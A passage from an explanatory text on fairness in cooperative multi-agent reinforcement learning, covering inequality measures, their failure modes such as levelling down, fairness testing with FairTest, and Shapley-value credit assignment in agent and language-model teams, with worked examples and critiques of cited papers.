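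### Questions to ask about an unequal team

A designer whose team has divided into unequal roles has several things to find out.

Repeating the training with different random seeds can help a designer tell whether chance determined which arrangement emerged. If the same one of two robots became the operator in all ten runs, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only once in 512 times. The designer could then look for a cause, such as a starting position closer to the machine.

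Whether the arrangement persists when circumstances change can depend on timing. Suppose robot A, the fixed operator, breaks down while training continues. The team's reward now depends on B alone, so B learns to operate the machine. If A returns before B has learned to operate it in every round, A's higher probability of operating it makes A the operator again. If A returns later, both robots try to operate the machine in every round, so both learn to do so less often, and chance again determines which one becomes the operator.

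The designer also needs to know whether the agent with the burden could do the other job. Grupen and colleagues' pursuers have separate networks, so a herder may never have learned to make a capture. Swapping the pursuers' positions during a test would help show whether it had. In Zarov and colleagues' organisations, every agent is the same model, and an agent's role comes only from its instructions and what it has read. An agent that tests code in one task could lead the next, so the roles in one task needn't create a lasting inequality.

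Finally, tasks differ in whether they require specialization. *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Patel, 2026) describes a training method that adjusts how differently agents act when they see the same thing. Across six versions of two cooperative tasks, the method kept these differences small where identical policies worked well and made them larger where the task required different policies.

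A task can require different behaviours without requiring each agent to specialise in one. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ties changes of behaviour to events in the task and measures a team's diversity regardless of which agent does what. A team could then always have one pursuer herding and another ready to capture, while individual pursuers switched between the two jobs.

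The two robots must also act differently in every successful round, but neither needs a fixed role. Suppose both follow the same rule. Each round, each robot tosses a coin to decide whether to operate the machine, until exactly one of them does, and from then on they take turns. On average they waste one round before their tosses differ. Over 100 rounds the team earns about 99, almost as much as with a fixed operator, and each robot's individual result averages about 49.5.

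## Measuring and testing fairness within the team

After deciding which outcome matters and to whom, a designer needs to measure how unevenly the team distributes it. Different measures in use can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two teams is fairer, and a team that achieves nothing gets the best possible score on some of them.

### Team fairness in bits

Grupen and colleagues measure team fairness by the mutual information between the team's reward vector, $R$, and the agents' identities, $Z$. A team has *exact team fairness* if

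$$I(R; Z) = 0$$

and *approximate team fairness* if $I(R; Z) \leq \epsilon$ for some chosen $\epsilon > 0$.

Suppose one pursuer makes 80% of the captures and the other two make 10% each. One way to score these shares is to ask how far their entropy falls short of the entropy of equal shares:

$$\log_2 3 - H(0.8, 0.1, 0.1) = 1.58 - 0.92 = 0.66 \text{ bits}$$

Another approach is to apply the definition of mutual information directly. If we pick one of the three pursuers at random without knowing which, the chance that it made the capture is one in three, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about whether it did. Knowing which pursuer we picked reduces the uncertainty to 0.553 bits on average, so the mutual information is about 0.365 bits.

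The entropy gap measures how much we learn about a pursuer's identity from hearing that it made the capture. The mutual information is a weighted average of this amount and the smaller amount (0.22 bits) we learn from hearing that it did not make the capture, which is true in two cases out of three.

Grupen and colleagues define the mutual information but compute something close to the entropy gap. Their appendix gives the score as $h(R) - h(R_{\text{uniform}})$, the entropy of the actual rewards minus the entropy of evenly spread rewards. Since evenly spread rewards have the highest entropy, this difference is never positive, and here it is −0.66. Mutual information can't be negative, so the sign must be wrong. Reversing it gives the entropy gap, which fits their graphs, where lower scores are fairer.

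The entropy gap and the mutual information are both zero only when the shares are equal, so the choice between them makes no difference to exact fairness. It does matter for $\epsilon$, because their scales differ. If one pursuer makes every capture, the entropy gap is 1.58 bits and the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

The tolerance also has to allow for chance. Even if all three pursuers are equally likely to make each capture, their shares in a sample of 100 captures will differ a little, and the entropy gap will average about 0.014 bits. A team whose true shares are 40%, 30% and 30% has the same gap. With only ten captures, the average gap from chance alone is about 0.15 bits.

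### Jain's index, the coefficient of variation and the Gini coefficient

Most studies use older measures of inequality. For outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, three common ones are Jain's index $J$, the coefficient of variation $CV$ and the Gini coefficient $G$:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i x_i^2}, \qquad CV = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{x}}, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2N^2 \bar{x}}$$

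For three pursuers, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Equal shares | Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | One pursuer has everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy gap (bits) | 0 | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.365 | 0.92 |
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) proposed their index for computer networks in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation in Shared Computer Systems*. Their example divides $20 among 100 people. If everyone gets 20 cents, the index is 1. If ten people get $2 each and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.1, the fraction of people who got anything. On this reading, a score of 0.51 for three pursuers is like sharing the captures equally between about one and a half of them.

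The index equals $1/(1 + CV^2)$, where $CV$ is the coefficient of variation, so the two measures carry the same information about a given set of outcomes. Reporting both therefore does not provide two independent checks of a study's result.

The Gini coefficient's highest value depends on the size of the team. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) explains that in a team of $N$ foraging agents, the coefficient reaches only $(N-1)/N$ when one agent does all the work. A value of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible result for two agents but not for ten.

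Jain's index and the Gini coefficient can miss the difference between excluding one agent and favouring one. Suppose four agents make 12 captures, split either (0, 4, 4, 4), where one agent gets nothing, or (2, 2, 2, 6), where everyone gets something and one agent gets extra. Jain's index is 0.75 and the Gini coefficient is 0.25 in both cases. The entropy gap distinguishes them (0.42 bits against 0.21), but reporting the lowest individual result is the simplest way to show the difference.

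None of the measures in the table shows which agent is worst off, since the scores stay the same if the pursuers swap results. Nguyen and colleagues make this criticism of the three older indices, but it also applies to the entropy gap and the mutual information.

Adding the same amount to every agent's outcome also changes the scores, although the gaps between agents stay the same. If each pursuer received a bonus of 1 for taking part, the shares in the example would become 1.8, 1.1 and 1.1, and Jain's index would rise from 0.51 to 0.94. Jain and colleagues consider this desirable, because people who all receive more should feel more fairly treated. But it also lets a designer make a team look fairer by including a reward that every agent gets anyway.

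Their index can also handle unequal claims by first dividing each customer's allocation by what that customer is entitled to. If one customer pays twice as much as another and receives twice the allocation, the index is 1.

Jain and colleagues let whoever applies their fairness index choose what to measure, and that choice can determine the result. In their simple model of a network, all users have the same response time, so the index for response time is always 1. But if some users are allowed three times as much data in transit as others, the index for throughput can fall to 0.75.

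### The Minimum Reallocation of Excess

Nguyen and colleagues propose a score that they say measures how much would have to change hands to make a team's outcomes nearly equal. It ignores any difference from the mean that is within a tolerance $\tau$, and records how far each agent lies outside it:

$$e_i = \max\left(0,\; |x_i - \bar{x}| - \tau \bar{x}\right)$$

The list of $e_i$ values shows who is outside the tolerance and by how much. The *Minimum Reallocation of Excess* (MRE) then compares each value with their average, $\bar{e}$:

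$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |e_i - \bar{e}|$$

This formula does not match its description. An agent's $e_i$ is the same whether the agent is above or below the mean, so the score is zero whenever all agents are equally far from the mean, however far that is. The table gives results with zero tolerance.

| Outcomes | Distances from the mean | MRE | Amount that must change hands for equality |
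|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (80, 10, 10) | (46.7, 23.3, 23.3) | 15.6 | 46.7 |

The second and third rows contradict Proposition 3 in Nguyen and colleagues' paper, which states that an *equalizing transfer* never raises the MRE. Such a transfer (economists call it a Pigou–Dalton transfer) moves some of the outcome from a better-off agent to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Going from (0, 0, 2, 2) to (0, 1, 1, 2) moves 1 from an agent that has 2 to an agent that has 0, yet the score rises from 0 to 1. A tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because for any $\tau$ below 1 the score still rises from 0 to $1 - \tau$.

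Their suggestion of scoring outcomes above and below the mean separately doesn't fully solve the problem either. If only the amounts above the mean count, the same transfer lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, as it should. But a transfer that turns (0, 4, 4, 4) into (1, 3, 4, 4) raises the score from 0.75 to 1.

A simpler fix is to use the total $E = \sum_i e_i$, which Nguyen and colleagues already compute. An equalizing transfer never raises $E$. With zero tolerance, $E/2$ equals the amount in the table's last column.

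The flaw may not show in every experiment. In one where four agents share a single server, the MRE ranks all eleven training methods in the same order as the older coefficient of variation. The risk is greater when the MRE is a training target, as in the paper's own method, because a team could meet the target by splitting into equal numbers of winners and losers.

### Levelling down

A team can also get a good fairness score by failing, which Grupen and colleagues call sharing "equitably in failure". The strength of this effect depends on how an analyst treats episodes without a capture. If these episodes count as a possible outcome, the entropy gap shrinks in proportion to the capture rate.

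| Captures by each pursuer in 100 episodes | Capture rate | Entropy gap, successful episodes | Entropy gap, all episodes | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 10, 10) | 100% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (8, 1, 1) | 10% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0% | Undefined | 0 | Undefined |

The team in the third row divides its captures just as unevenly as the one in the first, but its fairness score over all episodes is almost perfect. Scoring only the successful episodes removes this distortion, but leaves nothing to score if the team makes no captures. Jain's index is then 0/0, and an analyst who treats equal results as perfectly fair would record it as 1.

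Similarly, in the server experiment, the two methods with the lowest MRE were random behaviour, which kept the server in use 16% of the time, and a standard training method, which kept it in use only 35% of the time. Several other methods kept it in use about 99% of the time but left the worst-off agent with nothing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that low throughput is a trivial way to reduce inequality.

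*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in a game where agents race for one prize and get nothing if they all arrive together. One existing fairness measure divides the smallest number of arrivals for any agent by the largest, so a team whose agents all arrive together in every episode gets a perfect score while earning nothing.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the *levelling-down objection* to the view that equality is good in itself. On that view, a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level makes things better in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Parfit found this hard to believe. A defender of equality can reply that the disaster still makes things worse overall, because equality isn't the only thing that matters. This reply isn't available to someone who judges a team by a fairness score alone, because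 the score leaves out everything else.

Fairness measures don't show how well a team performs, so studies usually report performance too. For example, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports both the total number of apples eaten and the Gini coefficient for the apple games Harvest and Cleanup. In both games, a stronger preference for fairness generally led to more equal results. In Cleanup, though, the total showed that the new methods had little or no advantage in efficiency, which the Gini coefficient alone would not have shown.

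It also helps to report what the worst-off agent gets in absolute terms. In the table above, this is 10 captures in the first row, 30 in the second, 1 in the third and 0 in the last. Taking captures away from the other pursuers can't improve this number.

### One episode or many

Fairness scores also depend on the period they cover. *Ex ante* fairness means agents have equal chances before a run begins, and *ex post* fairness means they have equal results after it ends. Suppose a team makes one capture in each of 300 episodes, and only the pursuer that makes it gets credit.

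| How the team decides who captures | Jain's index for each episode | Jain's index over 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same pursuer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A random draw before each episode | 0.33 | Close to 1 |
| Strict turns | 0.33 | 1 |

All three teams have the same average score per episode, so that score can't be used to detect turn-taking. The random draw gives agents equal chances but unequal results in each episode, and the differences in results almost cancel out over the whole run. Strict turns give agents unequal chances in any one episode, because the order determines who will make the capture, but equal results after every three episodes.

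Team fairness is a condition on probabilities, which makes it an ex ante standard, so whether a team meets it depends on when those probabilities are assessed. If chance in training decides which of the three pursuers becomes the permanent capturer, all three have equal chances before training, but after training one of them will make nearly all the captures.

This can cause an error when researchers train the same team several times. Suppose one pursuer makes 80% of the captures in each of five training runs, but it is pursuer 1 in two runs, pursuer 2 in two and pursuer 3 in one. Each run has an entropy gap of 0.66 bits. If an analyst pools the captures from all five runs, the shares become 38%, 38% and 24%, and the gap falls to 0.03 bits. To detect fixed roles, the analyst has to score each run separately and then average the scores.

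Agents can end up with equal totals even if some had to wait a long time. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vehicles sharing a single-lane bridge. All may cross equally often in the long run, but one may still have to wait while another monopolizes the bridge for a long stretch.

Their standard for turn-taking is *Perfect Alternation*, in which each of $n$ agents wins exactly once in every $n$ consecutive episodes. For every such window, one of their scores divides the number of agents that won alone exactly once by the number of times any agent reached the prize. The sequence ABCABCABC scores 1, while AAABBBCCC scores only 0.19, although each agent wins three times in both. They have since developed a faster family of scores based on how evenly spaced an agent's wins are and how often it wins.

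The researchers tested their window scores on agents that learned from their own rewards in the race for a prize. In one experiment with three agents, the ratio of fewest to most wins was 0.99, which looks almost perfectly fair. But the main turn-taking score was 0.14, compared with 0.36 for agents that acted at random. That score also penalizes ties, so some of the shortfall may come from collisions rather than long runs of wins by one agent. The result shows that agents can win almost equally often and still take turns worse than random agents do. It doesn't show how well shared-reward teams take turns, because these agents were self-interested.

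The right period for measuring fairness depends on what people have a claim to. If two owners only care about the total wear on their robots, the long-run score is enough. When patients are waiting for scans, a clinic that gets all its appointments in the second half of the year has a complaint even if the annual totals are equal.

### Searching for unfair episodes

Averages over many episodes can also hide rare cases in which a team treats one agent very badly. Wang and Xie designed FairTest to find such cases in a trained team before deployment. FairTest records a *fairness failure* whenever Jain's index for the agents' individual rewards in one episode is at or below a threshold.

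The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects promising episodes and creates variations on them:

1. The trained team plays 7,500 candidate episodes.
2. A classifier estimates how likely each episode is to be fair, and a separate score measures how undecided the agents were between possible actions.
3. FairTest keeps 1,500 candidates, favouring those that no other candidate beats on both predicted unfairness and indecision.
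4. It creates new episodes from these in two ways. It joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a point where the team was in a similar situation, or it goes back to a random step, shifts the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the team continue from there.
5. It selects the most promising old and new episodes and repeats the process for three generations.

A full test has three such rounds and a stated budget of 18,000 episodes. Wang and Xie used three tasks with three agents each: moving to cover three landmarks, collecting food, and chasing prey. They trained some teams with IQL, in which each agent learns separately, and others with QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates into one estimate for the team. The table compares the average number of failures found over ten tests with the number found by the best of four other testing methods.

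| Task and algorithm | Failure threshold | Best other method | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, IQL | 0.80 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 0.80 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 0.67 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 0.67 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
| Chase, IQL | 0.80 | 883 | 4,523 |
| Chase, QMIX | 0.80 | 433 | 1,931 |

On average, FairTest found 221% more failures than the strongest alternative. In three of the six cases, however, another method found failures in a wider range of situations.

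The comparison may not be as even as it looks. In foraging, FairTest found more failures than its budget had episodes, probably because the budget doesn't count the candidates. The budget of 18,000 episodes is exactly three rounds of four populations of 1,500, and the candidates, at 7,500 a round, would add 22,500. These extra episodes probably don't explain all of FairTest's lead over random testing. In the chase with IQL, random testing found a failure in about 5% of episodes, so 22,500 more would have added about 1,100 failures, compared with FairTest's lead of about 3,600.

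Most of the gain came from screening the candidates. Without screening, the number of failures found in that chase fell from 4,523 to 1,046. But the classifier's inputs include each agent's accumulated reward, which is enough to compute Jain's index, so the classifier is largely detecting unfair episodes that have already happened.

The number of failures also depends on the thresholds, which Wang and Xie chose by looking at ordinary episodes and picking a level that was clearly unfair but not too common. In foraging, 0.67 is the score when two agents share the food equally and the third gets nothing. But one of the three foragers is more skilled than the others and can collect some items that neither of them could collect alone. Whether equal shares are the right standard for that team depends on what its members, or the people behind them, have a claim to.

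Because FairTest scores one episode at a time, it can't distinguish lasting inequality from turn-taking. A foraging team that left a different agent without food in each episode would fail every time, just like a team that always left out the same one. To tell them apart, a tester would have to check which agent was worst off in each failed episode.

Negative rewards, such as the predators' distance-based rewards in the chase, are a further problem. Jain and colleagues require outcomes of zero or higher, and warn that their index isn't meaningful for distributions that include negative values. If every reward is negative, the minus signs cancel and the index measures how evenly the predators share the total distance. Because distance is a penalty, the index then behaves differently from a measure of shared gains.

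| Average distance from the prey | Difference between nearest and farthest | Jain's index | Result at a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 6 | 0.67 | Failure |
| (20, 20, 26) | 6 | 0.98 | No failure |

The third predator trails its teammates by the same distance in both chases, but the team that stays close to its prey fails the test and the team that never gets near its prey passes. This is another form of levelling down.

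When some results are positive and others negative, fairness indices go outside their normal range. If robot A always operates the machine in the earlier example, the results after 100 rounds are −100 and 200. Jain's index is then 0.1, below its normal minimum of 0.5 for two agents, and the Gini coefficient is 1.5, above its normal maximum of 0.5. Reporting the difference between the robots' results is safer. This difference is 300 if A always operates the machine and 0 if they take turns.

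## Crediting members by contribution

A record of captures or wear shows what happened to each agent, but not how much the team's result depended on that agent. A pursuer that only herds makes no captures, yet the team might catch nothing without it. *Credit assignment* is the problem of determining how much each agent contributed. Researchers study it mainly to help agents learn, and they often call a good solution "fair".

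### The Shapley value

Any group of agents within a team is a *coalition*. Let $v(C)$ be the reward that coalition $C$ could earn without the other agents. The *marginal contribution* of agent $i$ to $C$ is the reward the agent adds by joining, $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)$.

This amount depends on who has already joined. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages it over every order in which the team could assemble:

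$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the whole team, $n$ is its size and $|C|$ is the number of agents in $C$. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before agent $i$.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the only method with four properties:

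- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the team's whole reward.
- *Symmetry*: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- *Null player*: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the reward is the sum of two parts, an agent's credit is the sum of its credits for each part.

Suppose a capture is worth 50. In case 1, the capture requires all three pursuers. In case 2, it requires pursuer 1 and at least one of the others. The table shows which pursuer's arrival makes the capture possible for each order in which they can arrive.

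| Order of joining | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Pursuer 3 | Pursuer 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Pursuer 2 | Pursuer 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | Pursuer 3 | Pursuer 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Pursuer 1 | Pursuer 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Pursuer 2 | Pursuer 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Pursuer 1 | Pursuer 1 |

In case 1, each pursuer completes the team in two of the six orders, so each gets a credit of 16.7. In case 2, pursuer 1 gets 33.3 and the others get 8.3 each.

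In case 1, the same pursuer might make every capture. The capture counts would then be as unequal as possible, even though all three pursuers contributed equally.

A simpler method, *leave-one-out*, compares the team's reward with the reward the team would earn without one agent. In case 1, this gives every pursuer 50, so the credits add up to three times the reward. In case 2, it gives pursuer 1 all 50 and the others nothing, although the team also needs one of them to earn the reward.

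### Learning from a share

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, turned the formula into a training method. A *Q-value* is the return that agents can expect after taking particular actions in a particular state. The method estimates each agent's share of the team's Q-value:

1. A neural network for each agent estimates its marginal contribution to a coalition. It receives the state and the coalition's actions, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions. (Estimating two coalition values and subtracting one from the other would be harder and less stable.)
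2. The method draws one or more random joining orders and averages the agent's estimated contributions. This average is the agent's share.
3. By the efficiency property, the shares should add up to the team's value. Training compares their sum with the team reward just received plus the discounted sum of the next step's shares, and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference.
4. Each agent changes its policy in the direction that raises its own share.

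If the three shares add up to 40 just before a capture worth 50 ends the episode, training raises their total. But the team reward constrains only this total, because the method never observes what two pursuers would have earned without the third. In any one situation, shares of 20, 10 and 10 fit a total of 40 as well as shares of 10, 10 and 20. Experience of many situations may help the networks distinguish between such splits, but the shares are not guaranteed to be the true Shapley values.

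The researchers compared the method with four others. It learned faster when three agents had to cover three targets and when three predators chased a prey. In a task where up to 20 cars crossed four connected junctions, it avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes, against 85.3% for the best alternative. In the easiest version, with one junction, an alternative did slightly better (93.7% against 93.3%).

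Wang and colleagues also concluded that the credit was fair, because predators nearer the prey tended to get more of it. The correlation between credit and closeness was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for the next best method. Closeness is a reasonable measure of contribution in their chase, where the reward depends on how near the nearest predator is, but it would work poorly in case 1, where a distant herder contributes as much as the pursuer that makes the capture.

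A second method, SHAQ, uses a different definition of a coalition's value. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, define it as the best that the coalition's members could achieve. Each agent has its own estimate $Q_i$ of the value of its actions, based on what it has observed, and after training it picks the action with the highest estimate. Training reduces this error:

$$\Delta = R + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a} Q_i(s', a) - \sum_i \delta_i\, Q_i(s, a_i)$$

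Here $R$ is the team reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a_i$ is the action that agent $i$ took. The weight $\delta_i$ is 1 if the agent gave that action its highest estimate. Otherwise it is a learned number that depends on the agent's own estimate and on the average estimates of randomly drawn coalitions. If every weight were 1, SHAQ would be the same as the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues.

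SHAQ learned to hunt in a grid world where each capture required two of eight predators and the team was penalized for lone attempts. Two predators making a capture had credits of 4.29 and 4.06. Two near a prey but not capturing it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two far from any prey had 2.47 and 2.84. SHAQ also had the highest median win rate on five of six difficult maps in the combat game StarCraft.

These credits are less informative when every agent acts well. In the paper's theory, agents that all take their best actions receive equal credit "regardless of their roles", which the researchers call extremely fair. Equal credits among such agents are therefore not evidence that they contribute equally. In case 2, each pursuer would get 16.7, although the Shapley values are 33.3, 8.3 and 8.3. A fourth pursuer that the team never needed would get 12.5, although its Shapley value would be zero.

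### The core and the convexity assumption

Both methods rely partly on a claim about stability. The *core* is the set of ways to divide a team's reward that give every coalition at least as much as it could earn alone, so no coalition could do better by leaving.

The Shapley value is always in the core if the game is *convex*. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, give the condition for any two coalitions $C$ and $D$:

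$$v(C \cup D) + v(C \cap D) \geq v(C) + v(D)$$

In a convex game, an agent adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one within it. Case 1 is convex, so equal credits are in the core. A division that gives one pursuer all 50 is also in the core, because no smaller group could earn anything, so a division can be stable without being fair.

Case 2 is not convex. Let $C$ contain pursuers 1 and 2, and let $D$ contain pursuers 1 and 3. The left side is $50 + 0$, because pursuer 1 can't make a capture alone, while the right side is $50 + 50$. The Shapley value is outside the core because it gives pursuers 1 and 2 a combined 41.7, and they could earn 50 without pursuer 3. The only division in the core gives pursuer 1 everything, since if pursuer 2 or 3 got anything, the other two could earn more without that pursuer.

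The papers on Shapley Q-value and SHAQ state a weaker condition, that two coalitions with no members in common can earn at least as much together as separately. Case 2 meets this condition, so the condition doesn't guarantee that the Shapley value is in the core.

A division outside the core might do no harm among simulated pursuers, since they can't leave unless their owners can withdraw them. But rewarding agents with their Shapley values can also cause problems in training. In the example of two robots with one machine, either robot alone could earn the team 1 per round, and both together still earn only 1, so even the weaker condition fails.

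Suppose A operates the machine with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. A adds $p$ to the team's expected reward if it is alone and $p - 2pq$ if B has already joined. A's Shapley value is the average of these, $p(1-q)$, so A can raise its credit by operating more often, even when B already operates in most rounds.

If the robots start at 0.51 and 0.49 and use the same size of update as before, A ends up operating in every round and B in about 87% of them. The team then earns about 0.13 per round, compared with 1 when it learned from the shared reward. Leave-one-out credit would avoid this, because A's credit would be $p - 2pq$, which changes with $p$ exactly as the team's reward does.

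### Later versions

Later researchers have tried to make Shapley credit more stable and more widely applicable. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, 2025) extends it to teams in which the designer controls only some of the agents. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the "notorious learning instability" of existing methods to the large number of coalition values they have to learn.

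Ding and colleagues point out that when a method estimates contributions badly, some agents may get too little reward for a long time and learn poorly. To prevent this, they divide half of the team's reward equally and the other half by Shapley value. In case 2, the credits become 25, 12.5 and 12.5.

Across five training runs per task, the method did best on all 21 simulated tasks, which included controlling robot hands and jointed robots. Versions with only the equal part or only the Shapley part did worse on the three tasks where they were tested.

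The paper also includes a theorem that the mixed credits are in the core of every convex game, but the theorem is false. Suppose pursuer 1 can make a capture alone and the others add nothing. This game is convex, and the only division in its core gives pursuer 1 all 50. The mixed method instead gives pursuer 1 33.3 and the others 8.3 each. The base salary protects agents that contribute little by giving up the null-player property.

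### Diagnosing a team from its reward

When a designer has only a team score, Shapley values can help show which agents the score depends on. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimate these values for a trained team. For each agent, they run one episode with a random coalition that includes the agent and another with the same coalition without that agent, then average the difference in team reward over many such pairs.

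The first test used three identical predators that shared a reward. The predators made unequal numbers of captures, and those with more had higher Shapley values. The sampled Shapley values differed from the exact values by about 5% on average.

In the apple game Harvest, one of six agents had a Shapley value near zero. It wandered without harvesting and sometimes hit the edge of the map. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. They also used Shapley values to trace a drop in equality partway through training to an agent that was contributing much less than the others. Unlike the equality score, the Shapley values could be calculated without a record of individual rewards.

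The results depend on how an agent's absence is simulated. The researchers tried making the missing agent stand still, act at random or copy a teammate's policy. In Harvest, standing still and copying a teammate gave Shapley values that differed by an average of 73 reward units, which is large given that the six agents earn 450 in total. Copying a teammate and acting at random differed by only about 20. The researchers recommend making the missing agent stand still where possible, because an agent moving at random can do damage, such as destroying apple patches.

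The method is also slow. A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ coalitions, more than a million for 20 agents. Sampling avoids running them all, but 1,000 samples per agent still took about ten hours for five agents in Harvest. The result is an average over many episodes, so it can't explain what happened in a particular one.

Heuillet and colleagues suggest that Shapley values show how equally agents share rewards, but this holds only when rewards go to the agents that contribute. In case 1, the Shapley values are equal even if one pursuer makes every capture. The method can therefore reveal unequal contributions when there is no reward vector, but it can't reconstruct the vector.

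### Credit in language-model teams

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a way to assign credit to individual messages in a team of language models. When the team succeeds, each agent first gets its Shapley value $\phi_i$. A judge, which may be another model, then labels each of the agent's messages $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ according to whether it furthers the agent's overall contribution. Message $t$ receives

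$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i \left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i)\right)$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of messages, $s_{i,t}$ is the label, $\bar{s}_i$ is the agent's average label and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent has a credit of 0.6 and sends three messages labeled $+1$, $0$ and $-1$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the messages get 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.6.

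When the team fails, there is no reward to divide. The proposal instead finds the first message that put the team off course and trains the agent to prefer a better alternative. It judges later messages separately, so an agent that tries to repair the mistake isn't blamed for it.

Yang and colleagues didn't test the proposal, which they describe as conceptual. Their claim that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit is wrong for Shapley values. If either of two agents could earn the whole reward alone, each gets half the credit. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which applies Shapley values to several answers from one model, also notes that answers that follow the same line of reasoning split its value equally.

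Two 2026 studies tested related methods. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trained teams in which a planning agent gives subtasks to workers. It describes its worker credit as Shapley-based but uses leave-one-out, which removes one worker's output and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The trained team averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best method without such credit. The share of worker calls that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. The method also rewarded valid tool use, so the higher average may not come from the credit alone.

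*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used true Shapley values in a task where agents search documents for contradictions. The team's answer is the combined list of its members' claims, so the researchers could score any coalition by leaving out the other agents' claims, without running the team again. Agents that report the same correct finding split the credit for it, while a wrong claim lowers the credit of the agent that made it. The agents' training reward combined this credit with the team score.

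| Training of four agents | Correct claims, as a share of all claims | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 10.5 |
| Team reward | 15.3% | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 15.9 |

The F1 score combines the share of claims that are correct with the share of all contradictions that the agents found. Under the team reward, the agents made more claims but a smaller share of them were correct, a problem that Shapley credit corrected.

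This shortcut works because the team's output is a simple list. In most tasks, removing an agent changes what the others do, so each coalition needs its own run. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says that Shapley credit often takes too much computation for this reason.

### Two meanings of fair credit

Fair credit can mean credit that accurately reflects how an agent affected the team's result, which is the sense that matters for learning. It can also mean that the people behind the agents get a just share of the benefits and burdens. On Broome's theory, for example, that share depends on how strong their claims are, and contribution may or may not strengthen a claim.

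The four properties of the Shapley value concern only how much agents add to coalitions, not their need, effort or wear. In case 1, equal credits of 16.7 would be accurate even if the herders travelled three times as far as the pursuer that made the captures.

Accurate credit can even make roles more unequal. In the earlier soccer example, the weaker player became a lazy agent because the team scored fewer goals when that player shot. Under a shared reward, the player may take many games to learn to stop shooting, since its learning signal also reflects everything its teammate does. With accurate credit, it could stop sooner. The team would improve, but the weaker player would get less practice.

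Like skill, contribution can result from past training. Suppose pursuer 1 is indispensable in case 2 only because it got all the practice. If the others had practised as much, any two pursuers might be able to make a capture. Each of the three would then have a Shapley value of 16.7. The original credits of 33.3, 8.3 and 8.3 describe the trained team accurately, but they are a poor reason to pay pursuer 1's owner four times as much as the others.

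The same question applies to the Harvest agent with almost no credit. Removing it made sense if it was a tool the team didn't need, but if it had represented a person with a claim to some of the apples, removal would have made that person's exclusion permanent. Before removing such an agent, a designer could train it with fewer teammates and then measure its contribution again. A higher value would suggest the agent had lacked practice rather than ability.

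Designers can also keep the two kinds of credit separate. They could train the pursuers in case 2 on whatever signal helps them learn, while the owners agree to split each 50 equally. But payments alone wouldn't give pursuers 2 and 3 the practice they missed.

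## Making the team fair through symmetric policies

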